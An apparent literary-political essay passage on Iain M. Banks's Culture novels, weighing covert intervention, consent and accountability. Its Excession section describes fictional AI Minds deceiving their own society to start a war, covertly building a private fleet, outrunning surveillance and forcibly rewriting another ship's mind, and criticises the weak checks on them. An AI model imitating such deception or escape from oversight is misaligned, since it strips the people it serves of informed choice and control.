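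Those reports may also leave Zakalwe out. He belongs neither to the Culture nor to the societies it sends him to, so his suffering might not be counted as a harm to either.

However, one man's misery cannot refute a claim about averages, and the Culture did not cause the worst of it, since Elethiomel had murdered Darckense before Sma met him. Norman holds that the Culture tries to intervene without breaking its basic rule that it exploits nothing and nobody. The counter-story shows only that Zakalwe is the hardest case for that rule.

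### Whether a mercenary keeps the Culture's hands clean

The Culture's own agents still kill, even though it hires an outsider. Early in *Use of Weapons*, raiders attack Sma, and Skaffen-Amtiskaw slaughters them so savagely that she is appalled. The Culture is also responsible for the deaths Zakalwe causes, just as a landlord who pays someone to frighten a tenant is responsible for frightening the tenant.

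Hiring mercenaries does shift the danger. Kara.Reviews' *use of weapons* remarks that a war in the cluster would not harm the Culture, which makes the politics there feel as if they don't matter. They matter a great deal to the people who live there. Unlike the Idiran war, which went to a vote, a small war fought by a few hired soldiers can go ahead without most of the Culture's citizens hearing of it. Hiring them therefore weakens one of the few checks the Culture has on its own use of force.

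The philosopher Cécile Fabre thinks that hiring mercenaries need not add a second wrong to any wrong in the war itself. She wrote *In Defense of Mercenarism* (2010) after the United States had used large private forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. She finds a weakness in the most obvious defence of mercenaries, that people are free to choose their occupation, but concludes that, under conditions drawn from the just war tradition, fighting for pay is not inherently objectionable.

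On that view, SC may hire Zakalwe if the war is just, but he can't judge that when he doesn't know which side SC wants to win. He has agreed to work for SC, but not to lead men in an offensive that SC will call off because it is succeeding. Unlike Zakalwe, Gurgeh, the game player whom SC blackmailed, didn't have an army relying on him.

SC makes this worse by rewarding Zakalwe with help finding Livueta. He wants to reach her so badly that he will accept risks and secrecy he would otherwise refuse.

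He isn't helpless, though. He evades SC for long periods, bargains over his price, and is fighting again in the prologue and epilogue, which take place after the main story. SC also treats him better than most armies treat their soldiers. If there is a second wrong, it is that SC conceals things from him and uses his guilt. SC could stop doing both and still employ him, but the novel gives little sign that it will. In a closing chapter called "States of War", Sma recruits another soldier whom war has badly injured.

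### The visit to Earth

In *The State of the Art*, the *Arbitrary*, a Contact ship run by a Mind, reaches Earth in the late 1970s. According to Yee (2000), the visitors classify the planet as a textbook "sophisticated stage three" society with odd ideas about property and money. Members of the crew go down to live among the inhabitants, who never learn that they are there. The ship could take over every radio frequency on the planet, but it amuses itself by sending the BBC World Service a postcard requesting David Bowie's "Space Oddity", which the BBC doesn't play.

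Sma argues for contact because humans make war, let their poor go hungry and have built enough nuclear weapons to destroy their own cities, while a ship overhead could help. In the teaching notes *Utopias Module Week 12*, Sawyer (2008) describes the dispute as one over whether the Culture should make itself known. Sma's proposal is therefore much more open than the operations she later runs for SC.

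Her colleague Dervley Linter wants the Culture to stay away. He decides to live on Earth for good and has the ship remove his Culture enhancements, including his drug glands. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, quotes his claim that the Culture is "the infection" and that its people have mutilated themselves. Humans are more natural, he tells Sma, "because they live the way they have to". She replies that they are no more natural than the Culture, just as being cruder does not make an amoeba more natural than a human.

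Leach sides with Sma, arguing that present-day humans evolved from earlier ones, so it makes little sense to treat the present form as the one true form and later changes as corruption. Linter's view is also weak because he chose Earth after growing up healthy and free in the Culture, and could have gone home. A mother who has lost two children to measles also lives the way she has to, and might not admire it as he does.

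Part of Linter's case holds despite that objection. Contact with so powerful a society could make human art, politics and religion seem pointless to the people who practise them, even if the visitors meant no harm. Linter would rather people had a hard life of their own than a comfortable copy of somebody else's. He accepts the hardship and risk for himself, and robbers in New York kill him, but he has no authority to accept either for anyone else.

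A third crew member, Li, proposes dropping a tiny black hole into the planet to get rid of its "incontestably neurotic and clinically insane species". He is partly joking, but the range of the debate is still alarming. The visitors discuss whether to rescue, preserve or exterminate some four billion people, none of whom is present.

The ship prefers to observe. Sawyer quotes its question to Sma, "How ... can we be sure we're doing the right thing?" In the end the ship decides against contact and keeps Earth as a control group in the Culture's long-term comparison of intervention with non-interference.

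### What it means to be a control group

In a medical trial, the control group does not receive the new treatment, so doctors can see what difference it makes to the patients who do. Contact's statistics depend on the same kind of comparison, so leaving Earth alone could count as honest record-keeping.

But patients in a properly run trial agree to take part, which humans never did. Doctors must also be unsure whether the treatment works, and must stop the trial if it becomes clear that it does. The Culture claims to have proved already that its methods generally improve people's lives. If that proof is good enough to justify overthrowing governments, it is hard to see why Earth should go without help to provide more evidence. The Culture's interventions elsewhere are less justified if it still needs that evidence.

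The *Arbitrary* has a partial answer, since a treatment that helps most patients may still harm a particular one, and the ship could honestly doubt that Earth would benefit. The Culture's methods also change, so old comparisons may be out of date. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't justify running a trial on people who never volunteered.

The Culture's decision to leave Earth alone has an ugly precedent. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the United States Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in Alabama, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. Those doctors lied to men who thought they were receiving care, whereas the Culture has promised humans nothing. But in both cases, people who could have helped let others suffer so they could learn from the results.

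### Restraint also has victims

In 1977, the Khmer Rouge were in the middle of a four-year rule of Cambodia that killed well over a million people through execution, forced labour and hunger. A ship like the *Arbitrary* could have stopped them within days. Critics of the Culture tend to leave out this kind of harm when they compare a society damaged by intervention with the same society left in peace. If the Cambodians had a right to be consulted before the Culture changed their country, they had at least as strong a right to be consulted before it decided to let them die.

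Banks agreed with the general point. In a 2010 interview with David Smith, which Norman quotes, he summed up the Culture's policy as "when in doubt, intervene". The reasoning, Norman explains, is that a society that has achieved peace and freedom would be wrong to enjoy them passively while others suffer. The *Arbitrary*, however, treats doubt as a reason not to intervene.

One reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who does not pull a stranger out of a river hasn't drowned him. Most people accept some difference of this kind, which explains why SC is more to blame for a botched coup than for a coup it never attempted. But the excuse becomes weaker as rescue becomes easier. A strong swimmer who only watches from the bank deserves serious blame, and the ship studying Earth is in a similar position because it would risk almost nothing by intervening.

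A better reply is that people left alone sometimes solve the problem themselves. In October 1977, a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person known to catch smallpox naturally, after a worldwide vaccination campaign on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated. By then, a cure from the *Arbitrary* would have saved very few lives and taken some of the credit for one of humanity's best achievements. The argument is much less persuasive for malaria, which still kills hundreds of thousands of people every year.

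The Culture also cannot ask for humans' consent to learn about it without revealing that it exists, so it has to make the first decision for them. Waiting leaves the choice open, because the Culture can make contact later but can never undo it. This is a sensible argument for delay if one thinks of humanity as a single long-lived patient, but delay does not help a person who will die this year.

So the objection from consent is not enough to show that the Culture should leave people alone, but it still counts against secrecy. The Cambodians needed rescue, and their need would have justified an open rescue at least as well as a hidden one. Sma wanted the Culture to reveal itself, after which humans could have accepted its medicine, refused its advice or told it to leave. The suffering on Earth is a strong argument for the open contact she proposed in 1977, but a much weaker one for the covert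 work she did later.

### A doctor and a bodyguard

Banks returned to the dispute in *Inversions* (1998), which never names the Culture. Two Culture citizens live under cover in rival countries on a planet that resembles early modern Europe. Local narrators who know nothing about their origins tell the story. Vosill is physician to King Quience of Haspidus, and DeWar is bodyguard to UrLeyn, the general who rules Tassasen after killing its emperor. DeWar tells UrLeyn's young son about a happy land called Lavishia, where two friends disagree about whether to help the poor tribes they meet. Readers gradually realize that the friends are DeWar and Vosill.

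Vosill believes in helping. She treats the king's ailments, talks to him about how he governs, and goes out in a storm to attend a sick child in a slum, to the disgust of her assistant, Oelph. Norman shows how she fits her science to her listeners, as when she tells the king, who has never heard of bacteria, that an ointment fights "particles of ill humour" in the air. Oelph slowly loses his contempt for the poor and eventually becomes royal physician. Vosill also has harsher means in reserve. When men are about to rape and torture her, a knife missile, a small flying Culture weapon, saves her.

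DeWar protects his employer and does not try to reform the country. An assassin kills UrLeyn anyway, and Tassasen falls into civil war, while Haspidus moves towards peace, greater equality and better science. The contrast seems to favour Vosill's approach, but Mina argues in *Travelling Theory in a Parallel Universe* that Quience was already a good ruler and that Vosill may only have hastened changes he would have made without her. DeWar also saves the life of UrLeyn's son, who grows up to be a scholar and ends the civil war. Mina suspects that the boy got his idea of a peaceful society from the Lavishia stories, and concludes that DeWar's example supports intervention more convincingly than Vosill's. Her conclusion rests on a guess about the boy's education, and many people presumably died before he was old enough to rule.

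DeWar's restraint is also incomplete. He keeps a military ruler alive with his sword, which means taking a side in that country's politics, whatever he thinks about reform. The *Arbitrary* could stay out of Earth's affairs because it stayed in orbit, but anyone who lives and works in a society will affect it.

Norman treats Vosill as evidence that the Culture is not an imperial power, because it gains no territory or advantage from her work in Haspidus. That is a fair point, but the king still spends years taking advice from a foreigner without knowing whom she represents, and he might have listened differently if he had known. He does hear her arguments, though, and often rejects them, and he can tell whether her ointment has helped his leg. The soldiers who followed Zakalwe had no such way to test what he told them.

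## Look to Windward: an intervention that started a civil war

In *Look to Windward* (2000), the people of the planet Chel did not know that the Culture was trying to change their society, so they could not argue or refuse as the king in *Inversions* can with his foreign doctor, Vosill. Special Circumstances wanted to free the lowest castes, but its intervention set off a civil war that killed billions. The novel opens years later, after the Culture has admitted its role, and follows some of the survivors.

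### Caste and war on Chel

The Chelgrians are furry, five-limbed people descended from predators. For thousands of years they have lived under a caste system whose upper ranks treat the lowest as barely human. The caste system extends into the afterlife. A device called a Soulkeeper stores its owner's personality at death, and the stored dead may then enter a real heaven. The Chelgrian-Puen, a part of Chelgrian society that has Sublimed (left the physical galaxy for another form of existence), run this heaven and decide who is worthy to enter. Nussbaum, in *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review on her blog Asking the Wrong Questions, describes them as enforcing caste literally from heaven.

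SC secretly manipulated Chelgrian politics until a low-caste politician won the presidency and began to reform the system. The lower castes gained control of the armed forces. According to Nussbaum, they immediately used those forces to wage a short, brutal war of revenge, which ended only after the Culture admitted its part in causing it.

Azad's subjects had no lawful way to change their government, but Chel filled its highest office by election. The Culture therefore interfered with the one procedure through which Chelgrians might have accepted or refused reform for themselves. Many low-caste voters may have wanted this president, but they were wrong to believe that the result was entirely their own doing.

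Counts of the dead vary. Nussbaum gives five billion, as does Publishers Weekly's review of *Look to Windward*. The podcast *Classic SF with Andy Johnson* gives four and a half billion in about fifty days. Banks once spoke of "millions", probably loosely. The higher figures fit the plot, because the Chelgrians seeking revenge want one Culture death for each of their own and plan to kill about a tenth of the fifty billion people on an Orbital.

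### The envoy to Masaq'

That Orbital is Masaq', where the Chelgrian composer Mahrai Ziller lives in exile. He left Chel before the war, in protest against the caste system, although Kirkus Reviews' *Look to Windward* describes him as leaving in disgust at the war. The Hub, the Mind that runs Masaq', has commissioned a symphony from him to mark the arrival of light from the second of two stars that exploded eight hundred years earlier, in the last stages of the Idiran war.

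Chel sends an envoy, Major Quilan, supposedly to persuade Ziller to come home but really to destroy the Hub. The Chelgrian-Puen have announced that the war dead may not enter heaven until someone avenges them with an equal number of Culture deaths. A senior priest offers the task to Quilan, who lost his wife in the war and no longer wants to live. The plotters block his memory of the plan in case a Mind reads his thoughts, and it comes back in pieces as he nears his target. They also put the personality of a long-dead admiral, Huyler, in his Soulkeeper to watch over him. Mysterious alien allies have supplied a device for placing wormholes, through which a weapon can reach the Hub.

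These plotters treat their agent more honestly than SC treated Gurgeh, since Quilan heard the plan and agreed to it before he forgot it. But they picked a man too grief-stricken to want to protect himself, much as SC exploited Zakalwe's longing to see Livueta.

Quilan places the wormholes, then discovers that the Hub has known about him all along because Huyler is a spy for the Culture. The Hub cannot trace where the wormholes lead, but it suspects that the "aliens" behind the plot may have been a group of warlike Culture Minds who thought their own society was becoming complacent. Like Quilan, the Hub is a veteran. It lost its twin in the war against the Idirans and has decided to destroy itself when the light of the second star arrives, after making sure that nobody on Masaq' will die as a result. Quilan, who has begun to doubt his mission, accepts its offer to die with it, and they die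 together during the climax of Ziller's concert.

The Culture then takes revenge by sending a shape-changing assassin, made of microscopic machines, to kill the priest and his closest associates. The assassin turns into a swarm of insects that eat the priest from the inside. Huyler receives a new body and a very comfortable life as an ambassador to the Culture, and he reports that he has nearly talked Ziller into going home. If the Hub's suspicion is right, Culture Minds armed the plot for which the priest and his associates were killed, but the novel does not show anyone sending an assassin after those Minds.

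### Vint on American power

Sherryl Vint argues for reading all this as a story about the United States in *Cultural Imperialism and the Ends of Empire* (*Journal of the Fantastic in the Arts*, 2007). She begins with the parallel between the Culture and the United States. Both are rich and heavily armed, are sure that their freedoms would suit everyone, and have meddled in weaker societies in the name of those freedoms.

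Vint uses a theory from *Empire* (2000), by the political philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, to explain how the Culture can be imperialist even though it conquers nobody and rules no colonies. Hardt and Negri distinguish old-fashioned imperialism, in which a state extends its rule over foreign land, from a newer kind of power that they call Empire. Empire has no capital and no fixed border. It grows by drawing people into its networks of trade, law, communication and culture until its way of life seems the only reasonable one. It also uses force, but presents this as police work on behalf of peace and universal rights. The Culture, which lives mostly in artificial habitats, wants no territory and exports its values, resembles this kind of Empire far more than it resembles the British Empire.

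Vint connects the theory to recent history through the novel's dedication, "For the Gulf War Veterans". Publishers Weekly also cites the dedication as a sign that Banks probably intended the parallels with American foreign policy. Hardt and Negri themselves use the 1991 Gulf War as an example. In their view, the United States fought it as the only power able to act in the name of global justice, and the war was important more for this reason than for any national interest it served.

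Yet Vint thinks the novel sides with the Culture. She argues that a benevolent empire works in Banks's fiction because his Minds really are altruistic and nearly omniscient. That makes the Culture a poor precedent for any actual government, whose subjects have to take both qualities on trust. Tim Ward, commenting on Nussbaum's post *A Political History of the Future* (2018), loves the books but similarly finds them useless as political allegory, because fantastic technology and superhuman intelligence ultimately solve every political problem in them.

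The dedication is the weakest part of the case. Quilan and the Hub are both veterans who cannot recover from what they saw and did, so Banks could have dedicated their story to veterans without making any point about foreign policy. The Gulf War was also an open war, with United Nations approval, to drive an invading army out of Kuwait, which has little in common with secretly influencing an election. The war's immediate aftermath is a better match, because an outsider had encouraged people to rise up without preparing for what would follow. President George H. W. Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Many of them tried, and Saddam's forces killed tens of thousands while the American army did not intervene.

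The novel came out three years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so that war cannot have been its model, although Ball (2017), in *The politics of Iain M. Banks novels*, suggests that the Culture's later disasters may be a reaction to it. Ball also claims that the Culture's interference ends in more deaths than the Idirans could have caused on purpose, but the five billion deaths in the civil war are well under one per cent of the casualties that Banks gives for the Idiran war.

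Tombomp, a reader on StoryGraph, was reminded of the 1994 Rwandan genocide and found the resemblance "kind of dodgy". The unease is reasonable, because a story in which an oppressed group slaughters its former superiors soon after being freed could serve as propaganda for keeping such groups down. But Rwanda is a precedent for what SC did. Belgium governed the country through a Tutsi elite for decades, then helped Hutu politicians into power shortly before it left, while attacks on Tutsi were already under way. In both cases a foreign power changed a society's hierarchy and did not protect the people who had just lost their position.

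Vint's judgement that the book favours the Culture is harder to settle. Nussbaum, who had found *The Player of Games* too pro-Culture, complained that *Look to Windward* was too anti-Culture. She thinks it indicts the Culture mainly through the Hub's despair. In her reading, the Culture's citizens want interventions because these add excitement to their lives, like the lava rafting that some of them do on Masaq', while the Minds have to carry them out and remember every death. Her reading is striking, but the deaths that haunt the Hub come from the Idiran war, which began with a vote and was hardly fought for excitement.

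The portrayal of Chel supports Vint's argument. Quilan watches one of his superiors torment and then murder a helpless low-caste servant, and every member of the conspiracy belongs to the high castes and thinks the system natural. Readers who dislike the Culture's meddling share that position with these characters. The low castes, for whose sake SC acted, hardly get to speak. Ziller, Quilan and the priest all come from the top of Chelgrian society, so readers never learn whether a low-caste survivor would call the war catastrophic, justified or both.

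However, the plot gives less support to the omniscience and altruism that Vint says make the empire work. The Minds did not foresee the war on Chel. If the Hub is right about who armed Quilan, some Minds were also willing to let billions of their own citizens die to keep the rest alert.

### Imperialism without profit

The Culture has no scarcity, so it had no need of Chel's land, labour or goods. This weakens the charge of imperialism more than Vint's framework suggests. Hardt and Negri are Marxists, and the Empire they describe is the political order of global capitalism, which spreads because capital needs new markets and workers. The Culture may spread in the same way, but their theory cannot explain why, because the Culture has no capital or wage labour.

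Some other motive must explain the intervention, and the invasion of Iraq suggests one. Nussbaum and Ward argued about the invasion in the comments on her 2018 post. Ward supposed Banks would have said that greed or hard strategic calculation drove the invasion, whereas the Culture has no material wants, and that Contact, unlike the invasion's planners, knows from long experience when and how to intervene. Nussbaum replied that political ideology had shaped the war, and especially the reconstruction of Iraq, as much as self-interest had. The war's architects shared SC's belief that "we know best" and that remaking another society in one's own image is plainly good. She thought that assuming a war needs bad intentions to end badly gives the Culture more credit than it deserves.

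Her argument doesn't prove that the two are morally equal. Breaking into a house to rob it is worse than breaking in to rearrange the furniture. But both are break-ins, and the owner may find it easier to get rid of the robber, who will leave when he has what he came for.

The Chel intervention also reveals a motive that the benefits of intervention had tended to hide. While reassuring Quilan about his mission, Huyler says that the Culture's people have grown blasé about interference and now try to do it with as few ships and resources as possible, "in search of a sort of mathematical elegance". Huyler's word is hard to rely on, because he is a Culture spy pretending to hate the Culture. But Banks gives the same explanation in his own voice on the *Look to Windward* page of the Iain Banks website. He says Contact and SC were "trying to finesse it too much". Once they could almost guarantee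 success, the art lay in succeeding with minimal resources.

Unlike a charity with a small budget, the Culture has practically unlimited resources, so it had no excuse for taking too few precautions to protect the Chelgrians. It took so few for reasons of style. It was much more careful with its own people, and had a spy inside Quilan's head when he threatened Masaq'.

A small intervention can have advantages. A large fleet over Chel would have looked like an occupation, and SC deserves some credit for bringing down Azad with a single game player. But SC could have kept its influence small and still prepared for trouble, for instance by keeping ships nearby that could destroy weapons once fighting began.

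Because the Culture has no scarcity, its intervention wasn't exploitation. But its members still got satisfaction from the work, and it made no difference to the Chelgrians who died that the reward wasn't money.

### What the Minds misjudged

SC seems to have underestimated how violently a species descended from predators might behave and how much hatred had built up over thousands of years of caste. It also seems not to have foreseen what the newly promoted low castes would do with an army. Nussbaum criticizes the whole design, writing that it was childishly heavy-handed to try to undo such an old hierarchy by changing the person at the top. She finds the plan so unlike SC's subtler work elsewhere that it is hard to take seriously as a test of the Culture's limits.

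None of these facts was hidden. In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks' *Look to Windward* reproduces, Ziller has the large forward-facing eyes and broad jaw of a hunter, and a party guest jokes about his predatory ancestors. SC had come to remove the caste system. Banks mentions both the predators and the castes as excuses the Culture might offer, and says they are "not good enough".

SC's mistake was probably in how it used what it knew. Its confidence came from a long record of successes, but Banks says that the Culture wasn't used to dealing with predators, so that record was a poor guide to Chel. A doctor who has given a drug safely to ten thousand adults still doesn't know the right dose for a baby. The more impressive the record, the easier it is to forget whom it leaves out. In a passage that readers collected in Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, a character reflects that "we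 always take our past successes for granted" and assume they point the way to the next one. He says that supposing the universe has our interests at heart is the most calamitous mistake.

The size of a failure matters as well as its rarity. Nussbaum notes that such disasters are vanishingly rare, even by the novel's own account. But suppose that 999 interventions out of a thousand each save a million lives, and that the other one is Chel. The successes save just under a billion people, and the one failure kills about five times as many. An organization that counted only how often it succeeded would report a success rate of 99.9 per cent. To support its claim of statistical proof, Contact would have to weigh each result by the number of people affected, and a method with a small chance of killing billions might fail that test even if it nearly always worked.

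More intelligence would have helped with some of this. A cleverer planner might have noticed that the record did not cover predators, or worked out what an angry army would do. But John Aegard, reviewing the novel for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, writes that even the Minds' thinking power, added to good intentions, cannot guarantee desirable results. His doubt is reasonable here, because whether a revolution turns into a massacre can depend on what a few officers do on a single morning, and a planner a thousand times cleverer may be only slightly better at predicting that.

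Intelligence can also make matters worse if it makes the planner bolder. A beginner who can barely reform one village leaves a wide margin for error. SC's Minds used their skill to work with a smaller margin, because they admired succeeding with fewer resources. If they had been even more intelligent, they might have attempted the same intervention with fewer ships instead of making it safer.

Secrecy added to the Culture's ignorance. Low-caste soldiers knew best how they felt, and if the Culture had proposed its reforms openly, some of them might have told it what they intended to do to their former masters. Frightened members of the upper castes would certainly have raised the subject. SC could presumably eavesdrop on Chel as much as it liked, but eavesdropping is a poor substitute for asking, because people cannot comment on a plan they have not heard of.

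Nussbaum thinks Chel is a bad case for judging the right to intervene, because anyone can condemn an intervention that kills five billion people. The harder question is whether SC would have been right if its plan had worked. The castes would have faded away without a war, the servant whom Quilan saw murdered might have lived, and the objection from knowledge would disappear. Chelgrians would have been far better off, but they would have gone on believing that they had freed themselves, and would have taught their children the same. The objections from consent and secrecy would still apply to how the change happened.

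### Confession as a remedy

In the novel, the Culture told the truth about its part in starting the war, and its confession helped to end the fighting when millions were dying each day. The confession was also brave, because it gave a heavily armed people a reason to hate the Culture, which led to Quilan's mission.

The Culture's confession also harmed Chel. Ziller observes that the Chelgrians can now blame someone else for the war and need not examine their own behaviour, and the high-caste plotters haven't examined theirs. A confession that takes all the blame can mislead people almost as much as a denial. The Culture is guilty, but low-caste commanders chose to massacre people, and generations of high-caste families had given them their grievance.

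The confession does less to answer the objection from secrecy, because the Chelgrians learned of the Culture's influence too late to prevent anything. They could argue about compensation and about how to treat the Culture in future, but they had lost the chance to say, before the election, that the army would be a problem.

The Culture told the Chelgrians the truth about an operation that had failed in front of the whole galaxy. Its operation against Azad succeeded, and Gurgeh never finds out that the drone that blackmailed him was working for SC. Admitting to a visible failure still leaves people with good reason to ask about the operations that didn't fail. To answer this objection, the Culture would need to disclose its successes too, on a fixed schedule that it could not adjust to suit itself.

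An apology normally includes some promise to behave differently, but the novel gives little sign that the Culture will. Huyler asks Quilan whether he has heard any Culture citizen suggest disbanding Contact or reining in SC. Banks insisted that the Culture learns from its errors and becomes more cautious. That may well be true of its forecasts, but its methods look much the same. After apologizing for secret interference, the Culture lets an envoy arrive with a Culture spy concealed in his Soulkeeper, and it ends the affair with a secret execution.

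The Culture's use of a spy is easy to defend, because Quilan had come to kill billions of people and warning his superiors would have let them try something else. Sending the insects to kill the priest is harder to justify. He was guilty of a monstrous plot, but the Culture could have accused him in public, with Huyler as a witness, and let Chelgrians of every caste hear what their leaders had planned in their name. A trial might also have revealed who supplied the wormholes, and some Minds may have preferred to keep that secret.

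The attempts at amends have a similar flaw. Aegard describes Ziller's reconciliation with his people as part of a reparations project that would partly soothe the Culture's conscience. Ziller has not volunteered for it, and he avoids Quilan for as long as he can. At a party in the first chapter, Kabe, an alien ambassador, remarks that their hosts mean well, and Ziller answers, "They mean ambiguously, sometimes." Moments later Tersono, a drone that works for Contact, draws Ziller aside to tell him that a Chelgrian is coming.

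The Hub has a more demanding idea of what it owes. It tells Ziller that it watched its victims die in the Idiran war, that killing is "wasteful, graceless, worthless and hateful", and that it means to protect the people of Masaq' in return. The Hub is sincere in its remorse and acts on it for centuries. But it chooses its own penance and the date of its death, and nobody it harmed has a say in either. Its remorse therefore does not answer the objection from accountability, which applies to the Hub as much as to the Minds that planned the operation on Chel.

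The Culture could have helped the low castes without deceiving anyone. It gave Ziller, a celebrated artist from a privileged family, a safe home on Masaq'. It could have offered one to every low-caste Chelgrian who wanted to leave, since a single Orbital has room for billions. The upper castes might have closed the ports, and those who stayed behind would have needed other help. But the people offered passage would at least have known who was offering it and could have refused. Banks objected to encouraging immigration because it looks too much like disguised colonialism, but secretly helping to choose another people's president looks more like colonialism than offering them a home does.

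## Excession: machines that deceive their own society

In *Excession* (1996), some of the Culture's Minds deceive the rest of the Culture as well as foreigners, whom Special Circumstances had deceived on Chel, to start a war the Culture has not chosen. Minds are the main characters, and the novel follows their quarrels and suspicions more closely than any other book in the series. This makes it the best place to test the objection from accountability, because the Minds that commit the wrong belong to the only group powerful enough to prevent it.

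### Luring the Affront into war

The Affront are a fast-expanding species of jovial sadists. Another species gave them the name as a reproach, and they took it as a compliment. One of their first uses of genetic engineering was to alter their females so that sex brings them only pain and fear. They abuse their junior males and subject species with similar relish. Yet they want good relations with the Culture. TV Tropes' *Excession* points out that the Culture would therefore look like the aggressor if it attacked them, even to stop the cruelty.

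Then an unknown object appears at the edge of Culture space, a perfectly black sphere that seems older than the universe and connects to the energy grid beneath space in ways the Culture had thought impossible. A similar object had appeared about two and a half thousand years earlier and then vanished. Banks calls this an Outside Context Problem, an event so foreign to a society's experience that nobody thinks of preparing for it. For once, the Culture is in the position of the island tribe in his example, which is prospering when an iron ship steams into its bay and the visitors aboard announce that the islanders are now subjects of an emperor.

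An informal group of senior Minds, the Interesting Times Gang, takes charge of the response. Some of its members see a chance to deal with the Affront. Philip R. Banks's online summary, *Excession*, describes how the Affront, who resent the Culture's interference, receive a proposal to use the object to strike back. They seize a store of Culture warships left over from the Idiran war, with help from the *Attitude Adjuster*, a Culture ship that seems to be a traitor but is part of the plot. The theft will give the Culture a respectable reason to fight a war it will win, after which it can reform the Affront by force.

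According to TV Tropes, the Affront don't seem to have been planning any betrayal of their own. The plotters supplied both the idea and the weapons, so they entrapped the Affront much as SC's drone entrapped Gurgeh. The plotters may have been right that the Affront deserved punishment, but they also helped to cause the betrayal.

The plotters had a serious moral case, because the Affront's victims were suffering every day and had nobody to help them. But the plotters could have made that case openly to the Culture, whose ships and habitats had earlier voted on whether to fight the Idirans. The Culture might have refused to attack a friendly neighbour, and the plotters evidently did not want to risk that. After a staged theft, everyone would still be free to vote on going to war, but they would be relying on a false account of who had started it. The plot therefore wronged the Culture's own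 members as well as the Affront.

### The diplomat's errand

Byr Genar-Hofoen, the Culture's diplomat among the Affront, knows nothing of this. He has lived with them for two years and prefers their company to that of his own people. SC gives him a mission to steal the soul of a long-dead starship captain, according to the publisher's description of *Excession* on Goodreads. The captain saw the object when it first appeared, and her stored personality is aboard the *Sleeper Service*. This huge ship has nominally left the Culture, and nearly all its passengers are in suspended animation.

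The mission is largely a pretext. The *Sleeper Service* has demanded Genar-Hofoen's presence in return for its help, because it wants to reconcile him with his former lover, Dajeil Gelian. Each had become pregnant by the other, which is possible because people in the Culture can change sex. He was unfaithful, and she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying. She has since spent forty years on the ship with her own pregnancy suspended. The ship's motive is kind, but it gets him there much as SC got Gurgeh to Azad, by letting him believe the journey has another purpose.

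SC rewards Genar-Hofoen with the body of an Affronter, and he goes back to live among them. Dajeil decides to have her baby. But neither of them has any influence on whether there is a war. Genar-Hofoen probably knows the Affront better than anyone else in the Culture, and could have told the plotters how its people were likely to behave in defeat.

Readers also learn about the Affront's character partly from the plotters. While travelling with the Affront, the *Attitude Adjuster* decides that their good humour is partly an act and that cruelty is the whole purpose of their lives. The judgement fits how they treat their females. But the ship is helping to trick them into a ruinous war, so it has a strong motive to believe that gentler means could not reform them.

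### Discovery, and the object's verdict

Several Minds grow uneasy about how the Interesting Times Gang is steering events and suspect a conspiracy, but their suspicions don't prevent anything. A Culture ship notices that the Affront have taken the old warships, but too late for the Culture to bring enough ships to the object to stop them.

The warship *Killing Time* asks other ships to keep a copy of its mind in case it dies, then attacks the stolen fleet alone. According to TV Tropes, the *Killing Time* takes control of the *Attitude Adjuster*'s mind and makes it conclude that it has done something unforgivable, and the *Attitude Adjuster* then kills itself. It may well have felt some guilt already, but nobody can treat a forced confession as a free change of heart. The attack also destroys a participant who could have named the others.

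The *Sleeper Service* ends the crisis. While pretending to be a harmless oddity, it has been working for SC and has secretly built more than 80,000 warships. When it races across the galaxy and releases them, the stolen fleet surrenders. As the ship approaches the object, the object responds with a wave of energy that would destroy it, so the ship sends the object a complete copy of its own mind. The wave stops, the object disappears, and the war ends very soon after it started.

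The Culture finds out about the conspiracy afterwards. It leaves the Affront as they were, so their victims gain nothing from the plot or its exposure. TV Tropes reports only that the plotters are "apparently punished". A punishment that even attentive readers can't describe is unlikely to deter the next Minds who think their cause is good enough.

In the epilogue, the object reports to its makers. It is an intelligent being that serves as a bridge for travellers between universes, and it has been judging whether the civilizations it met were fit to learn what lies beyond their own universe. It concludes that they are not ready, and it adopts the name Excession, just as the Affront adopted theirs. Because of the plot, the Culture missed out on knowledge it might have valued more than victory over the Affront.

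The verdict also puts the Culture in the position that humanity occupies in *The State of the Art*. A more advanced visitor has watched it, applied a standard that nobody explained, and left without allowing an appeal. The visitor had itself acted harshly, overwhelming the first explorers who approached it, and it judged everyone on a brief and very bad period that a few Minds had caused. If this seems unfair, the Culture's habit of judging other societies from orbit may be unfair too.

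### What can stop a Mind

The Culture has no courts, so what deters a Mind from breaking its rules is mostly the disapproval of other Minds. Minds regard it as disgraceful to read or alter a living person's thoughts, because they could do it so easily. Almost every Mind has obeyed this taboo for thousands of years, which is better compliance than most human laws get. Norman quotes an interview in which Banks said that only one ship ever broke it. That ship, the *Grey Area*, appears in *Excession*, and other Minds call it by an obscene nickname.

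But disgrace does not stop the *Grey Area*, which cares more about punishing murderers. The ship hunts war criminals who have escaped justice, and it kills one retired soldier by making him live through the deaths of his victims, one after another, until his hearts give out. Other Minds shun it, and some doubt that it still belongs to the Culture, but they let it continue.

Disgrace is also useless against an offence nobody knows about. The plotters kept their reputations until the end. They had joined the group meant to manage the emergency, so their good standing gave them influence over the investigation of the object.

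Other Minds could suspect the conspirators but could not search their thoughts. According to a passage from *The Player of Games* that Norman quotes, nearly all information in the Culture is free to everyone, except that a Mind's private knowledge is "as sacrosanct as the contents of the human brain". This rule protects the Culture from a Mind that could read all the others and so be close to a dictator. But it also lets a group of Minds plan a war in private, and the others will sometimes be unable to intervene until the harm is done.

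Watching the *Sleeper Service* from outside worked no better. Another ship, the *Yawning Angel*, had the job of following it, but the *Sleeper Service* turned its spare mass into engines and left its escort behind at about 233,000 times the speed of light. The fleet it had built inside itself was just as unexpected.

Readers usually enjoy this fleet more than any other part of the story, and it should worry them. It saved the Culture from a secret plot, but the fleet was also a secret. The Culture's members had never agreed that a single ship should own 80,000 weapons, and they could not have objected because they did not know. The *Sleeper Service* used its fleet to end the fighting with very little loss, but if it had shared the plotters' opinion of the Affront, it is hard to see what could have stopped it.

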